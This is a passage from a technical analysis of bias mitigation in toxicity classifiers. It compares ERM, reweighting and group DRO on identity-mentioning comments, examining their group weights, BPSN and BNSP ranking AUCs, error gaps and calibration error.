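The first term, the shift under reweighted ERM, is 0.93 for comments about gay people, where the base rate is 28.38%. If group DRO ends with twice as much weight on the toxic comments as on the benign ones, the shift grows to 1.62, and a calibrated score of 0.30 becomes 0.68. With half as much weight on the toxic comments, the shift is 0.23, and 0.30 becomes 0.35. The scores stay calibrated only if q1/q0 equals b/(1 − b), the ratio of toxic to benign comments, which is 0.40 here.

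Nothing in the objective favours that ratio. A model that recognises the identity but can't tell toxic comments about it from benign ones has to give them all the same score s. The toxic and benign losses, −log(s) and −log(1 − s), are equal only at s = 0.5, so group DRO would train the model to output 0.5 whatever the base rate.

The formula eventually breaks down for easy groups. A group whose loss stays below the maximum keeps losing weight, so q1/q0 becomes a ratio of two numbers close to zero, and the objective no longer determines that group's scores. If the worst group has an average loss of 0.60, the model could give every benign background comment a score of 0.45, for a loss of 0.598, without raising the worst-group loss. Group DRO can therefore allow severe miscalibration on the easiest and most common comments.

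Disputed labels cause another problem. If raters disagree about a certain kind of comment, the loss on it stays high however well the model learns, and group DRO can keep adding weight to it without benefit. Soma and colleagues suggest capping the weights when a few outlier groups might dominate. With 22 groups and a cap that spreads the weight over at least a quarter of them, no group could receive more than about 18% of the weight. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes another variant, which compares each group's loss with the lowest loss that any model could reach on that group.

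### Regularisation and the comparison with upweighting

Like fixed weights, moving weights lose their influence if the network fits every training comment, because a model trained by ERM then also minimizes the group DRO objective. Each group's loss is zero, so the update multiplies every weight by exp(η × 0) = 1 and the weights stop moving.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this on two image datasets and one text dataset. The text dataset, MultiNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut, much as it can use identity words in toxic comments. The researchers formed six groups from the three labels and the presence or absence of negation words. In the smallest group, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training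 examples, the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first.

After 20 passes through the training data, BERT classified at least 99% of every group's training examples correctly with both ERM and group DRO. Its worst-group test accuracy was 65.7% with ERM and 66.4% with group DRO. After three passes, group DRO reached 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ERM. Stopping early leaves some training errors, and group DRO spreads them across groups differently from ERM. Worst-group training accuracy was then 83.3% with group DRO and 78.6% with ERM.

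Early stopping is a form of regularisation, meaning anything that limits how closely a model fits its training data. A strong L2 penalty had an even larger effect on the celebrity photographs. With the usual weak penalty, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% for both methods. With a penalty 1,000 times as strong, it was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ERM. But stronger penalties did not help BERT, so the evidence for text models favours early stopping. Surana's two training passes are within the early-stopping range. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* instead changes the loss function so that training can trade off performance between demographic groups even if the model fits all its training data.

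A low training loss on 100 comments is weaker evidence of low loss on new comments than the same training loss on 100,000. To protect small groups, Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before comparing groups, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is chosen by tuning. With C = 1, this would add about 0.1 to the loss for toxic comments about Jews in Surana's data and 0.003 to the loss for benign background comments. On a set of bird photographs whose smallest group had 56 training images, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

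They also compared group DRO with upweighting, which aims at the same objective as reweighted ERM but picks examples from every group equally often instead of multiplying their losses. They tuned the penalty and the number of passes for all three methods, and selected the models with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. These were the worst-group test accuracies:

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
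|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity photographs | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the photographs, upweighting achieved most of the gain. On MultiNLI it did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others. This was the best early evidence that moving weights could do what inverse-size weights could not. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) later reported a better MultiNLI result for reweighting, 69.6%, but this was still below group DRO's 78.0%. Neither result shows that group DRO has the same advantage for toxicity, where the groups and labels are different.

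### The weights in Surana's run

Surana cut the step size from 0.01 to 0.001 to stabilise the group weights, but reports that the background still held 83% of the total. This is strange for a method meant to protect the worst-off group. If there were 22 training groups with equal starting weights, the two background groups would have started with 9%.

The way Surana formed the training batches may explain it. The model trained on 16 comments at a time, and after each batch, each group's weight was multiplied by exp(η × L_g). The published rule doesn't correct for how often a group appears. Surana lists oversampling comments that mention identities among future improvements, which implies that the batches contained the groups in their natural proportions. If so, most batches contained no comments mentioning most of the identity groups.

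Whether this would favour common groups is easy to test on paper. Two passes through 160,000 comments, 16 at a time, make 20,000 updates. Suppose that an absent group counts as having zero loss, and that every group has the same average loss of 0.25 whenever it is present. With no group worse off than another, the weights should stay equal. Using the group sizes estimated earlier, they would instead end up like this:

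| Training group | Training comments | Batches that contain it | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, background | 134,000 | 100% | 68% |
| Toxic, background | 11,700 | 70% | 15% |
| Benign, women | 3,900 | 33% | 2.3% |
| Benign, gay or lesbian | 740 | 7% | 0.7% |
| Toxic, gay or lesbian | 290 | 3% | 0.5% |

The background's total weight would be 83%, the same as Surana's figure. The exact match means little because the result depends heavily on the assumed loss. A common loss of 0.15 would give the background about 51%, and a loss of 0.5 would give it over 99%. In each case, weight shifts toward the background. At the original step size of 0.01, a loss of 0.25 would have given the background nearly all the weight, which would explain why Surana had to reduce the step size.

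Equal losses are unrealistic because most benign background comments are easy to classify. But if those comments had an average loss of 0.1 and the identity groups stayed at 0.25, an average loss of 0.37 on toxic background comments would be enough to bring the total back to 83%. A toxic comment with a score of 0.69 has that loss.

Zhang and colleagues analysed this type of update for convex losses. An algorithm that updates only the groups it samples, without dividing by the probability of sampling them, solves a different problem, in which each group's loss counts in proportion to how often the group appears. Toxic comments about gay people would appear in about 3% of Surana's batches, so an average loss of 2 on them (a score of 0.14) would count no more than a loss of 0.06 on benign background comments. Zhang and colleagues left out the division in one of their algorithms because dividing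 by small probabilities makes training noisy. They note that this favours groups with plenty of data.

Researchers can avoid the bias by sampling the groups equally or by correcting the update. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) derives the correction factors for several ways of sampling. In the code published with *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, every example command for group DRO turns on the "reweight_groups" option, which is consistent with the equal sampling in the algorithm.

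Other recent work has had similar problems. In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) trained on batches of eight lung scans, although one group had only five scans in the whole training set. They say that groups missing from a batch are given zero loss, so those groups' weights shrink. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) say standard group DRO is sensitive to noise when batches contain few of the groups. When they trained language models to label messages between patients and clinicians, the three smaller models did slightly worse with standard group DRO than with ordinary fine-tuning.

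The sampling explanation for Surana's weights is inferred, and there are at least two others. Toxic background comments may really have been the worst-off group, because they contain no identity word to raise their scores. But with equal sampling, their average loss would have had to stay about 0.44 above every other group's to produce the 83%, even as their growing weight pushed that loss down. The weights may also have started in proportion to group size and hardly moved, since benign background comments make up about 84% of the training data. A record of every group's weight and loss during training would show which explanation is right.

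Whichever explanation is right, the 20 identity groups together held only 17% of the weight at the end of training. They would hold about 91% under reweighted ERM, before the cap on weights, and about 9% under ERM, which is their share of the comments. Their influence may have been less than 17%, because a group's weight has no effect on batches that don't contain the group. In the equal-loss example, identity comments would contribute only about 3% of the weighted training loss by the end, a third of their contribution under ERM.

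Natural batches would also change the log-odds shift. When the groups for an identity are rare, toxic comments about it appear in about b/(1 − b) times as many batches as benign ones. This cancels the term log((1 − b)/b) and leaves only log(q1/q0). The background groups are too common for this term to cancel completely, so their scores could shift up by more than those of the identity groups.

Surana's run is therefore weak evidence about group DRO in general. It shows how one classifier behaved with most of its group weight on the background, and any difference from reweighted ERM may come from the sampling rather than the worst-group objective. Surana also tried only two step sizes. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) notes that developers normally have to train a separate model for each candidate value of the parameter that controls how far the weights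 can move from equality. A fairer test would sample the training groups equally, try several step sizes and repeat each run with different random starts.

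## Ranking: benign identity comments against toxic ones

Shifting every comment's log-odds by the same amount leaves the order of a moderation queue unchanged, but shifting identity comments by a different amount from background comments changes it. The usual measure of order is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect order gives 1.

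A high overall AUC can hide a poor order for one identity, because most of the comparisons involve only background comments. Borkan and colleagues therefore introduced three AUCs that specify where each comment comes from:

| Measure | Toxic comment | Benign comment | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mentions the identity | Mentions the identity | The model can't tell toxic from benign within the group |
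| BPSN AUC | Background | Mentions the identity | Benign identity comments score too high |
| BNSP AUC | Mentions the identity | Background | Toxic identity comments score too low |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where positive means toxic, and BNSP for the reverse.

### The three AUCs on eight comments

In this invented example, four comments mention gay people and four belong to the background. The last column applies the ideal log-odds shifts for reweighted ERM, which are 0.93 for comments about gay people and 2.44 for the background.

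| Comment | Group | Label | Score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gay | Toxic | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| B | Gay | Toxic | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| C | Gay | Benign | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| D | Gay | Benign | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| E | Background | Toxic | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| F | Background | Toxic | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| G | Background | Benign | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| H | Background | Benign | 0.05 | 0.38 |

Each measure compares two toxic comments with two benign ones, which makes four pairs. With the original scores, the subgroup AUC is 0.75 because B scores below C. The BPSN AUC is also 0.75, because F scores below C. The BNSP AUC is 1 because A and B both score above G and H.

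After the shifts, F outscores C and the BPSN AUC rises to 1. But B now scores below G, so the BNSP AUC falls to 0.75. The subgroup AUC stays at 0.75 because A, B, C and D keep their order. The overall AUC doesn't change either, because 14 of the 16 pairs are in the right order both before and after the shifts.

### What each AUC misses

Borkan and colleagues simulated several kinds of bias by changing the scores of an identity group while the background stayed well separated:

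| Change to the identity group's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small upward shift | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Large upward shift | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Large downward shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Toxic and benign scores closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Wider spread, without overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wider spread, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

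Subgroup AUC can't detect a shift in the group's scores, however large, because it is computed only from comments within the group. BPSN AUC misses downward shifts and BNSP AUC misses upward ones. Both also stay close to 1 when the model separates toxic from benign comments poorly within the group, as long as nearly all the group's benign comments score below the toxic background comments and nearly all its toxic comments score above the benign background ones.

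All three AUCs miss a shift too small to raise benign comments' scores above those of toxic ones. For this case, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap. Its benign version is the chance that a benign identity comment outscores a benign background comment, minus one half. The small upward shift gives 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5. Such a shift can still change which harmless comments moderators read first.

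Subgroup AUC doesn't measure how a model ranks members of one group against members of another, so it can miss large disparities. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, trained a model on data from COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The AUC within each group was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white defendants (0.701). But the model ranked a Black person who did not reoffend as safer than a white person who violently reoffended only 60% of the time. It ranked a white person who did not reoffend as safer than a Black person who violently reoffended 81% of the time.

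### Perspective before and after its correction

Borkan and colleagues used their measures to compare the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model. For the sixth, the developers had followed Dixon and colleagues in adding benign text about frequently attacked identities to the training data. On the 77,000 template sentences, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43, worse than chance, to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay", and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". The first version's subgroup and BNSP AUCs for these words were already at least 0.98, so it separated toxic from benign sentences containing them but scored both too high.

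The correction removed less bias than these figures suggest. The average equality gap for benign sentences containing "homosexual" fell only from 0.50 to 0.45, so nearly all of them still outscored other benign sentences. On real comments shorter than 100 characters, the range where the developers had added the most text, results improved for most identities. They did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which the developers had added no benign text. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed little.

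Five years later, *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited Perspective and four other commercial services and still found higher scores for some identities. It replaced majority identities with minority ones in otherwise identical sentences. LGBTQIA+ terms raised the average score on every service.

### Ranking under the three objectives

Surana's ERM model shows the same pattern of low BPSN and high BNSP AUCs. The subgroup AUCs below are for that model. Blanks mark identities with fewer than 50 toxic test comments, for which Surana did not estimate BNSP.

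| Identity | Subgroup AUC | BPSN: ERM | BPSN: reweighted | BPSN: group DRO | BNSP: ERM | BNSP: reweighted | BNSP: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Black | 0.756 | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 | – | – | – |
| Muslim | 0.868 | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 | – | – | – |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.848 | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 | – | – | – |
| Jewish | 0.885 | 0.850 | 0.928 | 0.883 | – | – | – |
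| Christian | 0.933 | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.903 |
| Female | 0.902 | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.892 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
| Male | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.914 |

Reweighting and group DRO both raise the BPSN AUC above ERM's for all eight identities, and reweighting raises it more for every identity except Black. Both methods also lower the BNSP AUC for all four identities that have one. The bootstrap intervals for these changes exclude zero. But Surana reports no intervals for the differences between reweighting and group DRO, and some of those differences are so small (0.016 for Muslims) that another training run might reverse them.

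Surana reports that the subgroup AUCs did not change, but gives figures only for ERM. These AUCs matter because changing how one group's comments rank against another's cannot improve them. Under ERM, a benign comment about white people outscores a toxic one about white people in 24% of pairs, and neither alternative to ERM appears to have fixed that.

Overall AUC fell from 0.940 under ERM to 0.926 under reweighting and 0.928 under group DRO.

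### How much the log-odds shift explains

Ranking changes only when an identity's comments and the background comments shift by different amounts. Under reweighted ERM, comments about white or gay people should move down by about 1.5 relative to the background. The benign ones then fall below more of the toxic background comments, which raises the BPSN AUC, and the toxic ones fall below more of the benign background comments, which lowers the BNSP AUC. The order of comments within each identity stays the same. The natural batches that Surana probably used for group DRO could have a similar effect.

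Kallus and Zhou give a formula that makes it possible to estimate the size of these changes. If the log-odds in each group follow a normal distribution, then

BPSN AUC = Φ((m_B1 − m_I0) / √(v_B1 + v_I0))

Here m_B1 and v_B1 are the mean and variance of the scores for toxic background comments, m_I0 and v_I0 are the same for benign identity comments, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lowering the score of every identity comment by a constant d adds d to the numerator and subtracts d from the numerator of the matching formula for the BNSP AUC.

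Suppose that ERM's scores are calibrated and that toxic and benign comments in the same group have equal variances. Calibration then requires the distance between the toxic and benign means to equal the variance, so a group's AUC and base rate determine the rest. For white people, the inputs are a subgroup AUC of 0.763 and a base rate of 28.2%. For the background, 0.940 and 8% are reasonable approximations. The results are close to Surana's:

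| Comments that mention white people | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, predicted | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| ERM, measured | 0.780 | 0.948 |
| Reweighted, predicted | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reweighted, measured | 0.884 | 0.830 |

So even a calibrated model would have a low BPSN AUC for comments about white people, because the base rate of toxicity in these comments is high and the model is bad at telling toxic ones from benign ones. A low BPSN AUC therefore doesn't prove that a model overstates the toxicity of an identity word. Evidence that models rely on such words doesn't prove it either. *UNMASK* (2026) describes ten text patterns that affected the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, on CivilComments-WILDS. Six of them contain identity words, but a calibrated model would also use these words when the rest of the comment didn't show whether it was toxic.

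For comments about Christians, the same calculation predicts the directions of the changes correctly but underestimates their size. The base rate of 9.4% is close to the background's, so the shifts differ by only 0.18, and both AUCs should change by less than 0.01. Surana measured a gain of 0.060 in BPSN AUC and a loss of 0.120 in BNSP AUC, the largest loss of the four. Something else must have lowered the scores of comments about Christians relative to the background.

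The model may have memorised the heavily weighted toxic comments, but that should also have reduced the subgroup AUC, which Surana says stayed the same. Alternatively, the background comments, which carried only about 9% of the total weight under reweighting, may have had too little influence on training to keep the benign ones at low scores. If all background scores rose, BPSN AUCs would rise and BNSP AUCs would fall for every identity, whatever its base rate. Comparing the average background scores under ERM and reweighting would test this explanation.

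### Fairer ranking or an exchange of errors

The case for calling the new rankings fairer starts from how one-sided ERM's errors were. A benign comment about white people outscored a toxic background comment in 22% of pairs, while a benign background comment outscored a toxic comment about white people in only 5%. People who wrote harmlessly about white people bore most of the cost of the ranking errors. Kallus and Zhou propose the difference between two such cross-group AUCs as a measure of unfairness. Here it is the BNSP AUC minus the BPSN AUC, and zero means balance:

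| Identity | ERM | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +0.168 | −0.054 | −0.011 |
| Christian | +0.039 | −0.141 | −0.035 |
| Female | +0.074 | −0.088 | +0.034 |
| Male | +0.099 | −0.068 | +0.029 |

By this standard, group DRO is the fairest method for all four identities, although it barely improves on ERM for Christians. Reweighting overshoots balance for every identity, and it leaves comments about Christians and women further from balance than ERM does. Its lead in BPSN AUC therefore comes partly from scoring identity comments too low.

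On the other reading, the methods only exchange one kind of error for another. They lower the scores of both benign and toxic identity comments, which reduces false positives but adds false negatives. The subgroup AUCs did not change, which suggests that the models did not get better at recognising abuse within any group. Under both methods, the BNSP AUC also fell by more than the BPSN AUC rose for all four identities that have both figures.

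This exchange can account for the lower overall AUC, which is a weighted average of the AUCs within and between groups. By the group sizes and base rates estimated earlier, about 17% of all toxic-benign pairs in the test set match a toxic identity comment with a benign background comment. Only about 7% match a toxic background comment with a benign identity comment. An average BNSP loss of 0.11 and an average BPSN gain of 0.07 then lower the overall AUC by 0.014, the drop that Surana measured under reweighting. (This assumes that the four identities without BNSP figures lost as much as the others.)

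A developer could make the same exchange without retraining. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2023) proves that two groups' rankings can always be merged so that the cross-group AUCs are almost equal, while each group keeps its internal order. The normal approximation suggests that subtracting one constant from ERM's scores for comments about white people would bring both the BPSN and BNSP AUCs to about 0.885, compared with 0.884 and 0.830 under reweighting. Anyone with ERM's saved scores could check this estimate.

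*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to show that a minority group can lose from such an exchange. Its weights make group and label statistically independent. They move each group towards the overall base rate instead of 50%, but the difference between two groups' shifts is the same as under Surana's weights. In one setting, a minority made up 20% of the data and had a base rate of 13.5%, against 10% for the majority. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' shares of missed cases, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority, where the share rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking it would not have revealed this increase.

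These simulated classifiers received the group as a direct input and learned from accurate labels. If the labels are biased, lower scores could be a correction. For example, if raters are too quick to call comments about gay people toxic, some of the comments labeled toxic that drop down the queue are harmless, and the measured BNSP loss overstates the damage. If the labels are accurate, abuse of gay people stays online longer while moderators read other comments first.

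Surana's figures better fit the interpretation that this is an exchange. The exchange may still be worthwhile for comments about white people, where ERM's errors were very uneven, but it is hard to justify for comments about Christians, where the errors were nearly balanced.

### Errors at a threshold of 0.5

A higher BPSN AUC doesn't guarantee fewer errors once a site applies a threshold. In the eight-comment example, a threshold of 0.5 wrongly flags comment C both before and after the shifts, although the BPSN AUC rises from 0.75 to 1. The error rate for comments about gay people stays at 25%. The two groups' error rates become equal only because the background rate rises from zero to 25%, now that G scores 0.86.

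Moderation services with nearly equal AUCs can have very different error rates. On a balanced sample of Civil Comments, the audit *Lost in Moderation* reports AUCs of 97.2% for Perspective and 97.4% for Amazon Comprehend. But Perspective missed 20.9% of the toxic comments and flagged 3.3% of the benign ones, while Amazon missed 8.1% and flagged 7.5%.

Equal AUCs for two groups don't prevent unequal error rates either. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) constructs a credit score with the same BNSP AUC for two groups of borrowers. At a threshold of 0.85, the bank rejects 30% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 60% in the other. These rates match at 0.72, but the bank then accepts about 25% of applicants who won't repay. Vogel and colleagues therefore train models with constraints that apply around the thresholds a user expects to need.

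Surana measured the error gap, an identity group's error rate minus the background's, at a threshold of 0.5:

| Identity | ERM | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +0.199 | +0.217 | +0.205 |
| Black | +0.167 | +0.228 | +0.147 |
| Muslim | +0.093 | +0.069 | +0.070 |
| Gay or lesbian | +0.165 | +0.126 | +0.137 |
| Christian | +0.038 | +0.017 | +0.012 |
| Female | +0.036 | +0.041 | +0.038 |
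| Male | +0.051 | +0.059 | +0.059 |

Reweighting improved the BPSN AUC for all seven of these identities but widened the gap for four of them. For white people, the gap grew by 0.018, or about five of the 276 comments. That is too few to show that reweighting made things worse, but the gap clearly did not narrow despite the large gain in BPSN AUC. For Black people, the gap grew by 0.061, or about nine of 146 comments.

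The gap combines false positives with false negatives, and Surana doesn't separate them. For reweighting and comments about white people, other figures in the paper limit how many of each there could be. The reported percentages fit a group of about 183 benign and 93 toxic comments. The benign comments have a mean score of 0.129, so their scores add up to about 23.6. The 19 benign comments that scored above 0.9 account for at least 17.7 of that, which leaves enough for at most 11 more comments above 0.5. Reweighting therefore produced no more than 30 false positives in this group.

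An error gap of 0.217 means the model made at least 60 errors on the 276 comments, even if it made none on the background. At least 30 of the 93 toxic comments about white people must therefore have scored below 0.5. If the background's error rate stayed near its ERM level of about 4.5%, the model missed at least 42 of them, or 45%. The ideal upward shift would instead have produced few missed comments and many false positives.

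## Calibration: whether a score means the same for every identity

Neither an AUC nor an error rate shows whether a score means the same thing for every identity. A classifier is calibrated within an identity group if, among the group's comments with a score of s, the share that raters call toxic is also s:

P(toxic | score = s, identity) = s

Using a single threshold for every identity requires only a weaker condition than calibration. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) calls this condition sufficiency. It means that once you know the score, the identity adds no information about toxicity. If a model's scores are calibrated, squaring all of them preserves sufficiency but not calibration.

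### Expected calibration error

Few comments share exactly the same score, so researchers sort them into score bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares the average score in each bin with the share of toxic comments there, and averages the absolute differences:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |average score in bin b − toxic share in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of comments in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose that 100 comments mention gay people and fall into three bins:

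| Comments | Average score | Toxic comments | Toxic share | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.07 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.078. Surana uses 15 equal-width bins and subtracts the background's ECE from each identity group's to get the calibration gap. With a background ECE of 0.010, the gap in this example would be +0.068.

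A classifier can have a low ECE over all comments and still be poorly calibrated for a small group. The 276 comments about white people make up 1.4% of Surana's test set, so an ECE of 0.087 within that group can add at most 0.0012 to the overall ECE.

### Why minimising the average loss favours calibration

ERM never uses identity labels, but its objective still pushes it towards calibration within each group. Liu and colleagues proved that for any group

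calibration error ≤ 2 × √(excess loss / (group share × κ))

The calibration error here is the average difference between the score and the true toxic share at that score, which ECE estimates. The excess loss is the difference between the model's average loss and that of an ideal score, which gives the true probability of toxicity for each text and identity. The constant κ depends on the loss function. It is 1 for squared loss and 2 for cross-entropy with natural logarithms. (Liu and colleagues give 2/log 2 for cross-entropy, the value for logarithms to base 2.)

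If a text has a true probability p and a score s, its excess cross-entropy is at least 2(s − p)², so a low excess loss means that scores are close to the true probabilities on average. In the worst case, all the excess loss comes from one group, so the group's average squared error is at most the excess loss divided by twice its share of the comments. The square root of that bound limits the group's average error. The group's calibration error can't be larger, because scores that are too high and too low partly cancel among comments with the same score. This argument doesn't need the factor of 2 in front of the root, but the factor allows the same formula to cover sufficiency.

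The theorem is weak for identity groups because each is a small share of the data. The background has 18,217 test comments and the white group has 276, so the bound is about eight times looser for the white group (√(18,217/276)). With an excess loss of 0.001, the bound on calibration error is 0.047 for the background and 0.38 for the white group. For gay or lesbian people, the keyword shortcut described earlier raised the average loss by 0.0035. An excess loss of that size gives a bound of 1.04, which is uninformative because scores can't be wrong by more than 1.

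Liu and colleagues also proved that the square root is unavoidable in general. In their example, the excess loss of a model trained on n examples shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but its calibration error shrinks no faster than 1/√n. The excess loss may also stay high if the model is too simple or if its inputs don't reveal a group that matters for the prediction. In their experiments on income data and on defendants in Florida, however, ERM came fairly close to calibration for many groups, including some that the model had no direct information about.

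A useless model can also be calibrated. A classifier that scores every comment about Muslims at the group's base rate of toxicity is calibrated for that group, but it can't tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

The theorem guarantees less for reweighted ERM and group DRO, because they don't minimise the average loss. In the log-odds shift derived earlier, for example, the best score for the reweighted objective has a large excess loss on the original data.

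### Calibration gaps under the three objectives

In Surana's comparison, the overall ECE was 0.013 for ERM, 0.042 for reweighted ERM and 0.134 for group DRO. On the background alone, the figures were 0.010, 0.025 and 0.118. These were the calibration gaps, with 95% bootstrap intervals:

| Identity | ERM | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +0.077 (0.064 to 0.144) | +0.232 (0.182 to 0.288) | +0.017 (−0.012 to 0.078) |
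| Black | +0.085 (0.077 to 0.180) | +0.230 (0.168 to 0.306) | +0.027 (−0.006 to 0.104) |
| Muslim | +0.061 (0.053 to 0.111) | +0.092 (0.058 to 0.133) | −0.014 (−0.038 to 0.037) |
| Gay or lesbian | +0.087 (0.075 to 0.166) | +0.153 (0.088 to 0.221) | −0.004 (−0.035 to 0.080) |
| Jewish | +0.134 (0.096 to 0.205) | +0.160 (0.082 to 0.243) | +0.011 (−0.024 to 0.122) |
| Christian | +0.032 (0.025 to 0.060) | +0.049 (0.027 to 0.075) | −0.008 (−0.021 to 0.018) |
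| Female | +0.029 (0.026 to 0.060) | +0.069 (0.047 to 0.094) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.037) |
| Male | +0.033 (0.030 to 0.066) | +0.085 (0.060 to 0.115) | +0.010 (−0.008 to 0.045) |

Surana concludes that ERM is miscalibrated on every identity, that reweighting makes this worse, and that group DRO removes the disparity only by being miscalibrated everywhere. Compared with ERM, group DRO raised the expected calibration error from 0.087 to 0.135 for comments about white people and from 0.071 to 0.104 for comments about Muslims. It lowered the error only for comments about Jews, from 0.144 to 0.129.

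Group DRO's overall ECE of 0.134 is inconsistent with the other figures. If they were all calculated with the same bins, the overall ECE couldn't exceed the average of the background's ECE and the identity comments' ECE, weighted by size. The background contributes 0.107, so the identity comments' ECE would have to be about 0.30, but no reported group exceeds 0.145. Surana may have calculated the overall figure differently. Either way, group DRO's scores are far less accurate as probabilities than ERM's.

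### How much of ERM's gap is noise

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite sample. Suppose ten comments each have a 50% chance of being toxic and the model correctly gives them all 0.5. Exactly five will be toxic only about a quarter of the time, and the toxic share will differ from 0.5 by 0.12 on average. With 1,000 such comments, the average difference would be only 0.013. Because ECE uses absolute differences, those in different bins add up instead of cancelling.

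For a calibrated model, the expected ECE is roughly

(0.8/√n) × Σ √(w_b × p_b × (1 − p_b))

where w_b is the share of comments in bin b, p_b is their probability of being toxic, and 0.8 is a rounded √(2/π). Noise therefore shrinks with the square root of the group's size. If ERM's ECEs were pure noise, multiplying each by √n should give similar numbers for groups with similar score distributions. The results range only from 0.91 for comments about Christians to 1.45 for those about white people, with 1.34 for the background, although the number of comments ranges from 83 to 18,217.

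The normal approximation from the ranking analysis estimates the noise in each group. It assumes a calibrated model with the subgroup AUC that Surana reports and the base rates from *WILDS* (15% for comments about Jews).

The bootstrap intervals offer a separate check. The toxic shares in the original test set already differ from the true probabilities by chance. Each bootstrap sample adds another random deviation of about the same size, and together the two are about √2, or 1.41, times as large as one alone. If an ECE is pure noise, the bootstrap values should therefore centre on about 1.41 times the reported figure. If it mostly reflects real miscalibration, they should centre close to the reported figure itself. The last column estimates this ratio from the midpoint of each interval, after adding back the background's ECE:

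| Identity | ERM's ECE | Expected ECE if calibrated | Bootstrap midpoint / reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.087 | 0.07 | 1.31 |
| Black | 0.095 | 0.09 | 1.46 |
| Muslim | 0.071 | 0.06 | 1.29 |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.096 | 0.09 | 1.36 |
| Jewish | 0.144 | 0.08 | 1.11 |
| Christian | 0.042 | 0.03 | 1.25 |
| Female | 0.039 | 0.03 | 1.36 |
| Male | 0.043 | 0.03 | 1.35 |

Noise alone could produce most of the ECE for six of the eight identities. On both checks, scores for comments about Jews and Christians are the most likely to be truly miscalibrated, although the Jewish group probably contains only about a dozen toxic comments. The background's ECE of 0.010 is tiny but partly real, since the expected noise is about 0.004.

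ERM's gaps don't show that it treats identities differently, even though their intervals exclude zero. If every score were calibrated, noise alone would still give the 129 comments about gay or lesbian people an ECE about 0.08 higher than the background's. Comparing each identity with a random background sample of the same size would not fully correct for this, because most background scores are close to 0, where toxic shares vary less. With calibrated scores, 276 background comments would have an ECE of about 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the same number of comments about white people.

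This doesn't prove that ERM is calibrated either. Noise doesn't simply add to real errors, because it cancels some of them. If ERM's scores for comments about white people were truly off by 0.06 in every bin, the expected ECE would be about 0.086, almost exactly what Surana measured. The test set is too small to distinguish an error of that size from good calibration.

Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues worked on reducing this bias in a 2022 paper, *Mitigating bias in calibration error estimation*, which is cited in *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of calibration methods. A simpler check needs only the saved scores. A program randomly labels each comment toxic or non-toxic, with the probability of toxic equal to the comment's score, then computes the ECE across all the comments. Repeating this 1,000 times shows the range of ECEs that a calibrated model would produce on those comments.

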